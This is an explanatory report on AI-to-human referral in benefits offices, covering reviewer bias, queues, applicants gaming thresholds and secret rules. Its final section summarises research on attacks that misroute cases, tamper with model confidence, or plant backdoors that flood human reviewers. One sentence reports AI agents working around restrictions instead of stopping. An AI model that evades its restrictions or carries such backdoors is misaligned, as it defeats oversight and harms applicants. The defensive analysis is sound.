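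In their model, each reviewer is always right about one group but no better than a coin toss about the other. Suppose 75% of reviewers are biased against group B and 25% against group A. If each case goes to a random reviewer, the expected accuracy is

- group A: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5%
- group B: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

Training then rewards the reviewers who agree with the system's combined answer. Most reviewers share the same bias, so the combined answer tends to be biased in the same way. Keswani and colleagues proved that under these conditions the 25-point gap does not shrink, however long training continues.

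They propose starting with some independent knowledge of who is good at what. A platform could match moderators to posts in their own dialect, or test each moderator on a small set of posts with verified answers. A benefits office could test its reviewers on 100 old cases whose facts have since become known.

They tried the remedy on 25,000 tweets with 40 simulated reviewers, 30 of whom were worse at African-American English. When the system began with two suitable reviewers for each dialect, it was right on 88% of tweets in African-American English and 72% of those in standard English. With randomly chosen reviewers, the figures were 87% and 66%. The remedy helped, but accuracy was lower on standard English, even though most of the reviewers knew it better. The experiment therefore supports the remedy better than it supports the theory of how bias persists.

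An office can easily miss this kind of bias. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 20 of 100 entitled people in group B, and the model learns to refuse the same 20, their decisions match in every case. Only outside evidence, such as successful appeals or a review by another office, would reveal the problem.

### How well people override software

Reviewers also differ from one another. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A judge there decides every case after reading a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The software does not settle any cases or select some for referral. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

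Under the law, judges were supposed to release most people while keeping down missed court dates and new arrests. A judge who releases more people will see more of both for that reason alone, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, but cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone.

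An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges, plus or minus about 28 points, did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. More accurate judges tended to have smaller racial gaps in release rates among defendants who posed the same risk.

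Years of experience made no detectable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money problems, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

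A benefits office shouldn't assume that 90% of its caseworkers are worse than its software. Caseworkers receive the cases where the software's confidence is low and a person has more chance to help, whereas the bail algorithm made a recommendation in every case. A caseworker can also ring an employer, while the judges usually decided before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. In a study of child maltreatment hotlines that Keswani and colleagues cite in their 2021 paper, human reviewers often caught mistaken risk scores.

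But the office can copy the method by assigning referred cases to caseworkers at random. If a second person checks 50 of each caseworker's decisions every month, the margin of error on a 5% error rate is about 6 percentage points after the first month, which is too wide to rank individuals. After a year it would be under 2 points.

Outside pressure on reviewers may not improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before they faced re-election and then returned to their usual rate, while misconduct rates barely changed.

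### When referrals arrive faster than staff can decide them

Even excellent caseworkers can't help people whose cases they haven't reached. Suppose the example office receives its 10,000 applications every month. Its 2,100 referrals arrive at a rate of 105 a day over 20 working days, but its ten caseworkers can decide only 100 a day. After six months the backlog is 600 cases, and a newly referred case waits six extra working days. The average extra wait across everyone in each group is 2.7 days for group B and 0.9 for group A.

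The shortfall is only 5%, so a manager might not notice it for weeks. But the backlog keeps growing, and after a year it adds 12 days to the wait. Someone who wanted to slow the office down could also create such a backlog on purpose.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) observes that the usual theory assumes a referral has a fixed cost and gets an immediate answer. The paper adds congestion to the model. On a platform, human decisions also help train the software, so a backlog delays both the decisions and the software's improvement.

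Congestion can make a referral cost far more than the decision itself. One extra case on the first day makes everyone who joins the queue afterwards wait a hundredth of a day longer. If 105 people join each day for six months, they wait about 125 extra days in total. If a day's wait costs an applicant 5 euros, the extra referral costs the others about 625 euros, compared with 50 euros for the decision.

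The simplest solution is to hire more staff. One more caseworker would raise capacity to 110 cases a day and clear the 600 cases in another six months. Two would clear them in 40 working days. At 50 euros a decision, each extra caseworker costs 500 euros a day. If the office had hired at the start, it would have needed only one half-time caseworker.

Asking the existing staff to work faster may cost more than paying for the extra decisions. If they handle 105 cases a day and their accuracy drops from 95% to 93%, they make 42 more mistakes a month. At 500 euros each, these mistakes cost 21,000 euros, while paying for the 100 extra decisions would have cost 5,000 euros.

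Another option is to lower the threshold so that the machine keeps more cases. This is risky with the original model, because its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy for group B. The retrained model is safer, but at 0.90 it refers 1,200 people a month from each group, or 120 a day in total. The more accurate model would therefore lengthen the queue, adding 24 days to the wait after six months. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.80 would cut referrals to exactly 100 a day, but would raise the number of wrong decisions in group B from 98 to 138 a month.

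Those 40 extra mistakes cost 20,000 euros, which is also what the office would save on 400 caseworker decisions. The lower threshold spares 400 people a wait, but the machine gets 60 of their cases wrong, compared with 20 for caseworkers. If most of the extra mistakes are wrongful refusals, which the office values at 1,000 euros each, it should hire the staff.

Mixing routine cases into the queue can raise the share of sound claims, but it also makes the queue longer. At an office where only 10 of every 100 referred claims are sound, adding 20 routine sound claims would raise that share to 25%, and reaching 50% would take 80. Pesenti and colleagues compared only 10% with 50%, so nobody knows whether 25% would be enough. The example office probably doesn't need to do this, because its caseworkers approve about two thirds of referred cases.

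Adding routine cases also lets caseworkers check a sample of automated decisions, which the office needs people to do anyway. Mixing in 800 of them over six months would add about 7 a day to the queue, and caseworkers wouldn't know which cases were checks. The office would have to pay for this time on top of whatever it does about the backlog.

Telling reviewers how the system selected their cases takes little effort. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning them that the mix of cases may be uneven, though they did not test whether this helps. A caseworker who knows that most referred claims are sound has less reason to worry after approving ten in a row. But the warning could also make her careless about the eleventh, so the office should first try it with half its caseworkers and compare the two groups' mistakes.

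Information about the particular case is riskier. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges saw recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, possibly because a judge who follows the software is easier to defend if things go wrong. Pesenti and colleagues recount that in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people who saw the model's prediction on a deferred case were drawn towards it. The prediction is by definition unreliable in these cases, and adding a warning may not undo the effect.

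A system might show its prediction only when it is likely to help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen, published in 2023, in which people assessed defendants' risk before trial. People first made their own estimate, and the system revealed the algorithm's score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate. They did better than people who always saw the score. A benefits office could try this without changing who decides, but each caseworker would have to record a first judgement before seeing any of the system's output. An office with a backlog may not have time for that.

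## Predict how applicants will try to change their route

The calculations so far assume that people fill in the form the same way whatever the routing rule, but some will fill it in differently once they or their advisers know roughly what sends a case to a caseworker. They can leave out an odd job, reword an explanation or attach an extra letter. An office can predict much of this before launch by working out how much people value each route and how hard it is for them to make their case look different.

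Research on this problem is called strategic classification. It treats the problem as a game in which the institution first announces a rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change what the institution sees. Applicants do so if the gain outweighs the money, effort and risk involved. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. An institution that plays it well considers how applicants will respond when it chooses its rule.

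Most of this research covers rules that can only accept or reject. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) also lets the institution refer a case, so its model is the closest to an office with two routes.

### A model with referrals

The model makes these assumptions:

- Applicants have a true score, which they can't change, and a visible score, which they can.
- The machine approves anyone whose visible score reaches a fixed line. The office chooses only which cases to refer.
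- Automatic approval is worth 1 to an applicant. Refusal and referral are both worth 0.
- A wrong decision by the machine costs the office 1. A referral costs it a fixed amount, and human mistakes don't come into it.
- Applicants know the rule and respond in whatever way suits them best.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the best referral rule never leaves the office worse off than having no referrals, because referring nobody is one of the options. This guarantee doesn't apply to an office that chooses its rule badly.

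They also prove that the office should change its plans to account for manipulation only for cases the machine would approve. Among cases the machine would refuse, the office can refer the same ones it would refer if everyone were truthful, because nobody makes an effort to be refused. If the machine ranks applicants sensibly, an office that expects manipulation has no reason to keep every case it would keep if applicants were truthful, plus others.

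In the worked example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and people with positive scores are qualified. The machine approves visible scores of 0 or more. Moving a visible score by a distance *d* costs the applicant *d*², and approval is worth 1, so nobody moves further than 1. A referral costs the office 0.3. The table compares an office that refers nobody with one that refers every visible score between −1 and 1.

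| True score | Share of applicants | No referrals | Referrals between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 25% | Refused | Refused |
| −1 to 0 | 25% | Move up to 0, wrongly approved | Stay put, go to a caseworker |
| 0 to 1 | 25% | Approved | Move up to 1, approved |
| 1 to 2 | 25% | Approved | Approved |
| Office's loss per applicant | | 0.25 | 0.075 |

Without referrals, a quarter of all applicants get approved by cheating. With referrals, an unqualified applicant would have to reach 1 to get past the caseworker, which is too far. The machine makes no mistakes, and the office's only loss is 0.3 for each case it refers. It refers a quarter of its cases, so the total loss is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

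The result depends on manipulation being fairly difficult. If people could move by up to 3 instead of 1, the best band would run from −2 to 2. The office's loss would still fall, from 0.50 to 0.325, and only half as many unqualified people would manipulate. But those who did would have to move much further, and total manipulation by unqualified people would rise by a quarter. If people could move by more than 4, the office would gain nothing from referrals.

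### Who pays for the deterrent

Alkarmi and colleagues measure manipulation only among unqualified applicants, and in the example it drops to zero. They note that qualified applicants may manipulate too, but leave them out of the total. The calculations in the rest of this part follow from the paper's assumptions but do not appear in it.

Without referrals, qualified applicants with true scores between 0 and 1, a quarter of everyone, could apply truthfully. Now they have to raise their visible score to 1 or go to a caseworker. On average, this burden equals a third of the value of approval, exactly the same as the burden unqualified applicants used to take on by cheating. The total amount of manipulation hasn't changed, but qualified applicants now do all of it.

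For example, a woman with a valid benefits claim might leave out two weeks of casual work because an adviser told her that claims with irregular income go to a caseworker. She gains nothing she isn't entitled to, but her file is less accurate, and she may be in trouble if someone checks it.

The deterrent in the example doesn't come from human review either. If the office referred nobody and moved the approval line from 0 to 1, everyone with a positive true score could still reach the line, nobody else could, and the office's loss would be zero. The caseworkers spend all their time on people the machine would have correctly refused.

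Human review is more useful when the machine is unsure who is qualified. Alkarmi and colleagues simulated this uncertainty by adding noise to the link between score and qualification. The best band of scores to refer to humans was consistently wider when applicants manipulated than when they were truthful. But as the noise grew, referrals undid less of the harm from manipulation, because noise also makes manipulation less effective.

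### Manipulation at both edges

The least realistic assumption for an office is that referral is worth nothing to an applicant, since caseworkers approve some of the people they see. Suppose a referral is worth 0.25, for instance because it brings a one-in-four chance of approval. Applicants will then move by up to 0.5 to get one, since 0.5² = 0.25. They will also try less hard to avoid one, moving by at most 0.87, because automatic approval now gains them only 0.75 more than a referral.

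| True score | Share of applicants | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1.5 | 12.5% | Stay put, refused |
| −1.5 to −1 | 12.5% | Move up to just above −1, go to a caseworker |
| −1 to 0 | 25% | Stay put, go to a caseworker |
| 0 to 0.13 | 3% | Stay put, go to a caseworker |
| 0.13 to 1 | 22% | Move up to 1, approved |
| 1 to 2 | 25% | Approved |

This calculation again extends the published model. Applicants now manipulate at both edges of the band. At the lower edge, people who expect a refusal try to look doubtful enough to be sent to a caseworker, and at the upper edge, people who expect a referral try to look certain enough to avoid one. The referral rate rises from 25% to 41%, and the office's loss rises from 0.075 to about 0.123.

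Applicants may be more tempted to cross the lower edge, from refusal to referral. At the example office, a 30-day wait at 5 euros a day costs an applicant 150 euros, so someone sure of approval would pay at most that much to avoid a caseworker. If the benefit pays 800 euros a month for a year and caseworkers approve 5% of the claims the machine would refuse, a referral is worth 480 euros to an applicant facing refusal. An office that worries only about people avoiding its caseworkers would miss this larger incentive, and also the people who lengthen the queue for everyone else.

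When only a person can refuse an application, as with Canada's visitor visas, the lower edge disappears. Everyone the machine doesn't approve goes to a caseworker, so nobody needs to manipulate the system to reach one.

### What happened at two real cutoffs

The best field evidence comes from cutoffs for welfare benefits. These cutoffs decide who qualifies rather than who sees a caseworker, but they show how records change when people know the threshold.

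Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied Colombia's first Census of the Poor, which ran from 1994 to 2003. Interviewers asked families about their housing, schooling, income and utilities, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The data cover about 18 million people in towns and cities.

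Sometime after July 1997, the government gave local officials the formula. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which families had nothing to gain from a low score, and found no such gap. They also found none when they applied the formula to all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers.

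They also looked for families in the same town and month with almost identical answers, and found about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records. Of these, 97% were below the cutoff, compared with about half of those in the 1993 survey. One town had supposedly interviewed some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

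Officials, rather than applicants, were probably responsible for most of this. The jump was larger in towns where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election. It was somewhat smaller where more people read newspapers or more community groups kept watch. So an office that finds a suspicious pattern at its threshold shouldn't assume that applicants caused it. Its own staff may be moving cases across the line to shorten the queue or help someone they know.

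The country of Georgia provides better evidence of manipulation by applicants. Its main welfare programme pays households less as their score rises, with the biggest drop at a score of 65,000. A household that disagrees with its score can ask for another interview after a year. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) found that the distribution of first scores was smooth around 65,000, while final scores bunched just below it. About 10% of households just under 65,000 asked for another interview, compared with 30% of those just over it. There was no such jump in interviews that the agency itself started.

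Asking for another interview isn't cheating, and a household just over the cutoff has the most reason to correct an honest mistake. But households that asked were less likely to report livestock the next time, while their reported land and housing didn't change. They may have hidden the animals or sold them. McConnell and Millán-Quijano put the cost at no less than 25% of what the programme first spent on the households they studied. But those who responded to the cutoff were more often rural and somewhat poorer than the other households near it, so an office that treats them all as fraudsters will mostly be punishing the poor.

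### A test for bunching

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) introduced the density test, the standard way to detect this kind of bunching. McCrary's example is a doctor who plans to give a real drug to patients in one waiting room and a placebo to those in another. If patients find out, they crowd into the first room. Crowding on one side of a cutoff similarly suggests manipulation.

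The test has three steps:

1. Count the cases in narrow bands of the score, making sure that no band straddles the cutoff.
2. Smooth the counts on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bands nearest the cutoff.
3. Compare the two estimated heights at the cutoff, and test whether the difference between their logarithms is zero.

If the threshold is 0.90, and the smoothed counts are 300 cases just below it and 500 just above, the log difference is ln(500) − ln(300), or about 0.51. That is too large to be chance unless the office has very few cases.

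An office should run this test before it judges the two routes by comparing cases just above and just below the threshold. If well-advised applicants all end up just above 0.90, the office would be comparing people with advisers to people without them.

The test can fail when some people move up while others move down. McCrary imagines teachers who lower the marks of pupils who would benefit from summer school and raise the marks of those it would harm. If the two groups are the same size, the counts stay level. This is a serious problem for a confidence threshold, because applicants have reasons to move in both directions. People whom the machine would approve want its confidence above 0.90, and people whom it would refuse want it below. Suppose there would be 100 cases of each kind on each side of the line, and 30 of each kind cross it:

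| | Just below 0.90 | Just above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed approvals | 70 | 130 |
| Proposed refusals | 130 | 70 |
| All cases | 200 | 200 |

A test on all cases finds nothing, even though 60 people have changed route. The office should therefore test proposed approvals and proposed refusals separately.

An office can also miss manipulation if it has few cases near the cutoff. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review of these methods, describes a simple check for cases very close to the cutoff. If nobody is manipulating, each case should be about as likely to fall on one side as the other. Suppose an office finds 60 cases just above the cutoff and 40 just below, a jump of 50%. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven almost 6% of the time, so the result doesn't meet the usual 5% standard for evidence of manipulation. With 600 and 400 cases, the evidence would be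 overwhelming. The review also lists a version of the test for scores that take only certain values, which an office needs if its software rounds confidence to two decimal places.

A test that finds no manipulation therefore doesn't show that none occurred. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, applied a stricter test to data from 36 publications that compare cases on either side of a cutoff. It checks whether the data can rule out a jump of a given size in the number of cases at the cutoff, while the usual test checks only whether they prove that a jump exists. In more than 44% of his 45 tests, the data could not rule out a jump of 50%. An office should decide beforehand how large a jump would worry it, and keep collecting cases until it can rule out a jump that large.

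Finally, a jump can occur without manipulation, because a form with few possible answers may produce clusters of scores. The easiest safeguard is to copy the Colombian comparison by recording scores when nothing depends on them, for example in a trial run before the threshold takes effect.

### Some people can manipulate more easily than others

Manipulation takes knowledge, time and often money. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) compares it to preparing for the SAT, the American college admission test. Richer families can pay for courses that raise a student's score without making the student better prepared for college.

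The model has two groups, one of which can manipulate its scores more easily. The institution knows this but has to use the same cutoff score for everyone. Suppose anyone with a true score of 50 or more is qualified. People in group A can raise their visible score by up to 20 points, and people in group B by up to 10.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest affordable increase | 20 | 10 |
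| Line that would sort the group perfectly | 70 | 60 |
| Mistakes if the line is 65 | Approves true scores of 45 to 50 | Refuses true scores of 50 to 55 |

Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for every line a sensible institution would choose. Unless the line sorts one group perfectly, it lets in some unqualified people from the group that manipulates easily and shuts out some qualified people from the other.

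Helping group B can backfire if the office then raises its threshold. Suppose the office most wants to avoid refusing qualified people, so it starts with a threshold of 60. It then pays for advice that lets people in group B gain up to 15 points for the same effort that used to gain them 10, and raises the threshold to 65. A qualified person in group B with a true score of 55 used to need 5 of the 10 points she could gain, and now needs 10 of 15. A person in group A with the same score now needs 10 points instead of 5. Nobody in either group is better off, and only the office gains, because it wrongly approves fewer people in group A. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common. An office that offers free help with its forms can avoid the problem by leaving its threshold unchanged.

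Referral rates can also differ between groups whose true circumstances are identical if one group finds it harder to raise its scores. In the earlier model, where scores between −1 and 1 are referred and referral is again worth nothing to applicants, suppose people in group B can raise their scores by only 0.5. Every qualified person in group A still reaches automatic approval, but people in group B with true scores between 0 and 0.5 can't, so they go to a caseworker. The referral rate is 25% for group A and 37.5% for group B. Alkarmi and colleagues didn't calculate this example either. But it should worry any office that explains a referral gap by saying that one group's cases are harder, because some of the gap may only reflect who had help with the form.

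*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines a rule's social burden as the average cost a qualified person bears to get accepted. It proves that when an institution becomes more accurate by raising its threshold to guard against manipulation, this burden always increases. The gap in burden between groups also grows. If manipulation costs group B twice as much as group A and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap equals group A's burden. A rule that raises group A's burden from 10 euros to 30 raises group B's from 20 to 60, and the gap from 10 to 30.

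This happens even when costs are equal, if qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so every increase in the required score added more to the burden on Black borrowers than on white borrowers. The study had to assume a cost for each extra point, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars.

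Groups with equal approval rates can face unequal burdens in trying to change their results. According to *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022), this burden depends on how far a group's refused members are from the approval threshold. If an office refuses 30% of each group, but those refused in group A are 5 points short and those in group B are 20 points short, group B faces a much heavier burden. The paper shows that suitable separate thresholds can reduce the burden on the disadvantaged group, although they raise the legal questions mentioned earlier.

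Milli and colleagues still see a case for guarding against manipulation, and give the example of an aid agency after a disaster. People in need can't easily change how they look on paper, so a very strict rule would be cruel, but false claims use up money meant for them. The agency should set its cutoff somewhere between what is best for truthful applicants and what is best against perfect manipulators. They also suggest raising the cutoff gradually, since people take time to learn how a rule works.

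### Make the routes more alike

The most direct defence is to reduce what people gain by switching. In Georgia, households bunched at 65,000 but not at 57,000, where the drop in benefits was a third as large. If the example office cut the caseworker's queue from 30 days to 10, avoiding it would save a qualified person 50 euros instead of 150, and many people wouldn't pay an adviser for that smaller saving.

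The office should make the human route better for qualified people without making it more lenient. In the model with referrals, suppose caseworkers approve qualified people so quickly that a referral is worth 0.75 to a qualified person and still nothing to anyone else. Then only qualified people with true scores above 0.5 manipulate, half as many as before, and nobody manipulates at the lower edge. If caseworkers also approved a quarter of unqualified people, unqualified people would start moving up into the queue again.

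The office's loss rises from 0.075 to about 0.113 because the qualified people who stop manipulating accept a referral. But the extra money pays for reviewing truthful applications, which seems better than saving it by making qualified people disguise their circumstances.

An office can also add a step between the two routes. If a caseworker takes a two-minute look at cases where the AI's confidence is between 0.85 and 0.95, and fully reviews only those below 0.85, no single cutoff separates an instant decision from a month's wait.

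### Add some chance near the line

With a sharp threshold, a tiny change in confidence can save an applicant the whole wait. The office could instead let the chance of referral fall steadily from 100% at a confidence of 0.85 to zero at 0.95. Raising a score from 0.89 to 0.91 would then cut the chance of referral by 20 percentage points. If the wait costs an applicant 150 euros, that change would be worth 30 euros instead of the full 150. An applicant would then lose money by paying an adviser 50 euros to make it.

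The incentive remains, since going all the way from 0.85 to 0.95 is still worth 150 euros. More people also have some reason to try, because every small increase now helps a little. Like any random rule, this one can send identical applications down different routes. Alkarmi and colleagues mention earlier work on random rules but don't test any, so the case for this defence rests mostly on arithmetic.

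Random checks just above the threshold are easier to defend. McConnell and Millán-Quijano describe the decision to manipulate as a gamble. If *q* is the chance that the agency discovers the manipulation and *p* is the chance that it works otherwise, a person will try it if

*p* × (1 − *q*) × gain − *q* × penalty > cost of trying.

Suppose avoiding a caseworker is worth 150 euros, the manipulation works 80% of the time if nobody notices, and the penalty is 500 euros. If the office catches 5% of manipulators, trying is worth 114 − 25 = 89 euros on average. If it catches 20%, trying is worth 96 − 100 = −4 euros, and nobody has a reason to do it. If 800 cases lie between 0.90 and 0.92, checking a fifth of them means 160 extra reviews, or 8,000 euros. This assumes caseworkers spot every false form they check. If they spot only half, the office has to check twice as many cases.

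A penalty also frightens honest people. Someone who isn't sure how to describe her casual work may not apply if a mistake could cost her 500 euros. The office can get some of the same deterrent effect by making the check thorough and reserving penalties for clear lies.

### Rely on evidence that is hard to alter

In the model by Hu and colleagues, applicants change the item that raises their score the most for each unit of effort. Suppose a well-worded job description adds 2 points and takes an hour, while a payroll record adds 5 points and would take ten hours to fake. Applicants will work on the wording, which adds 2 points an hour, and leave the payroll record alone. The office should therefore find out which easy changes to a form raise the AI's confidence the most, and give those items less weight.

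Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built this idea into model training. Their method accounts for how hard each kind of behaviour is to manipulate and searches for a rule that still works after people have responded to it. In a large field experiment in Kenya, such rules did better than rules from standard training. They are also meant to work when everyone knows them, which removes much of the reason to keep them secret.

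Ignoring items that are easy to fake has two drawbacks. First, these items may also be informative about honest people, so the office loses some accuracy. Second, the people with the least hard evidence are often those with short records. A rule that trusts only payroll data, for example, would prevent a good deal of manipulation but send most unpaid carers to a caseworker. The office can reduce the number it sends by asking carers for documents it can verify with the issuer, such as a landlord or a doctor.

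### Should the office keep the rule secret?

Many institutions hope to prevent manipulation by hiding the rule. The Home Office has never disclosed most of the criteria its marriage triage tool uses. EIN's *Marriages involving Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians are disproportionately investigated, PLP says* reports that the department argued publication would make sham marriages harder to detect and deter. A tribunal accepted that the department could withhold the criteria. The charity Public Law Project argued that this ruling lacked evidence and adequate reasons, but an Upper Tribunal judge rejected that argument in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024).

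Colombia seems to support secrecy too, since the jump at 47 appeared soon after the formula became known. The government kept the formula for its next census secret. But the people who used the first formula were mostly officials, and an institution can't easily hide a rule from the staff who run it. Camacho and Conover also cite research that found that individuals manipulated the second census despite the secrecy.

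Secret rules also become known as people use the system. Visa applicants compare notes online, and advisers see hundreds of outcomes. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations. An office also can't assume that software acting for applicants will respect its limits. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that AI agents had worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

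Hiding the rule can even increase the number of mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who don't know the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. People who know the rule and see that they can't meet it have no reason to alter their form, so the institution can learn from truthful data. If they have to guess, they may alter the form without gaining anything, and the institution learns from false data.

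In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with how long people remember old rules and how many different situations they can make look the same. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the one that followed it, the number of mistakes can be about 10 times as high. These are upper limits, not forecasts, and the model doesn't include a human route. Memory of old rules would matter less in an office that rarely changes its rule, though that rule would also be easier to learn.

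Secrecy is also unfair in a way the average error rate doesn't show, because it increases the difficulty of manipulation most for people without an adviser or a well-informed friend. In the model by Hu and colleagues, a wider gap between groups in how hard manipulation is causes a single cutoff to wrongly approve people in one group and wrongly refuse people in the other. Secrecy also hurts honest applicants, because they don't know which missing document is holding them up.

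Keeping the criteria secret also makes bad rules harder to find. According to the Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, the tribunal that let the Home Office withhold its criteria also agreed that "there will be some indirect discrimination" in the system. This is the charity's account of a ruling it lost. If it is right, the tool treats some couples worse, and they can't check whether the hidden criteria justify that.

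An office can still reasonably withhold confidence scores and the timing of random checks, and limit the number of resubmissions. If applicants could see the exact score of each application and resubmit as often as they liked, they could learn by trial and error how to change their route. The office should publish the kinds of evidence it uses, the usual reasons for a referral and how long each route takes. It should also tell each referred person what would settle the case. Someone who learns that the office couldn't confirm her income for March can send her March payslip, which is more useful to both sides than guessing what would change the software's decision.

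## Guard against tampering with the model's confidence

An applicant who rewords an explanation or leaves out a job changes the model's input. Other people can interfere with the confidence score more directly. Outsiders can alter a document so that the model misjudges it, or slip bad examples into the training data. The institution that owns the model can go further and train it to be unsure about whomever the institution chooses. An office can guard against tampering by outsiders itself, but someone independent has to check for tampering by the institution.

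### Attacks that misroute cases

Research on image recognition showed more than a decade ago that changes too small for a person to notice can make a model misread a picture. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also alter a case slightly to make a routing rule send it to the wrong place. The paper studied a form of learning to defer in which the model and the experts stay fixed, while a separate trained rule chooses who gets each case.

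An untargeted attack is meant only to keep the case away from the best decision-maker. A targeted attack sends it to a recipient the attacker chooses, perhaps a reviewer who makes many mistakes. Montreuil and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could profit by steering cases to a partner who earns a fee for each one. A benefits office that pays contractors per review should take that possibility seriously.

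Their main experiment used small photographs in 100 categories and three simulated experts, one of whom knew only a few categories. The table gives the share of photographs that the whole system got right.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Cases steered to one of the two stronger experts | 54.4% and 45.4% | 62.4% and 62.1% |
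| Cases steered to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

During training, the defence searches for the small change to each case that would shift the routing scores most, and penalises the rule in proportion to that shift. This trains the rule to treat nearly identical cases alike.

Finding the rule with the lowest worst-case loss is computationally intractable, so the method minimises a simpler objective. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough rule, getting close to the best value of a closely related objective also gets close to the lowest worst-case loss. This doesn't guarantee high accuracy under attack, as the 49.8% in the table shows. The proof also covers only changes up to a fixed size and assumes that the altered input misleads the routing rule but not the experts, so it doesn't apply to someone who forges an entire payslip.

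The defence lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when nobody attacked. If all mistakes are equally bad, it is worth having only if untargeted attacks affect more than about 15% of cases. But mistakes caused by an attacker may be more expensive. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs the example office 500 euros, and each one an attacker causes costs a year of benefit, or 9,600 euros. The defence is then worth having once attackers alter about 1% of cases. The loss was smaller on other tasks, at half a point in a test on detecting objects in photographs and zero in a test on predicting house prices.

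An attacker can do more damage when developers train the model and the routing rule together. In *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that altered inputs can then change both the prediction and the route. They propose a similar defence for that case.

An office with a simple confidence threshold has no trained routing rule to attack, but an attacker can still tamper with its confidence scores. The attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) changes a model's confidence without changing its answer, which is enough to change the route with a threshold of 0.90. Better calibration doesn't necessarily help. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several ways of getting language models to state their confidence, and one that made them much better calibrated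 also made them easier to attack.

Training for accuracy under attack may not help either, because it can make the model worse at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains for both accuracy under attack and good ranking. The model should stay confident when a small alteration leaves its answer right, and become less confident when the alteration causes a mistake, so that the case goes to a person.

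An office can also limit the damage without retraining the model, for example by confirming a payslip with the employer instead of trusting the scan. The random checks of automated decisions help too, because an attacker can't avoid them by raising the model's confidence score.

### Flooding the reviewers

Some attackers only want to use up the reviewers' time and don't care how a case ends. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) was the first paper to show that an attacker can trigger the fallback in systems that pass doubtful cases to people.

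One attack targets systems with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to the input could have altered the model's answer. If the proof fails, the system abstains and a person may have to take over. The attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness triggered by a particular mark in the input. Backdoors usually make a model give a wrong answer, but this one makes the proof fail.

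In one test on handwritten digits, doctored examples equal to 1% of the training data cut the share of answers that could be certified from 88.3% to 15.6% on images with the mark. The share needing a fallback therefore rose from about 12% to 84%. On ordinary images, the certifier's success rate barely changed, from 87.5% to 86.6%, so a test before launch would have shown nothing unusual.

A dishonest supplier who trains the whole model can hide the backdoor even better. In another test, the model still read 98.6% of the marked digits correctly, but the certifier couldn't certify any of them at the strictest setting. An office that buys its model from a contractor therefore can't rule out a backdoor by measuring accuracy.

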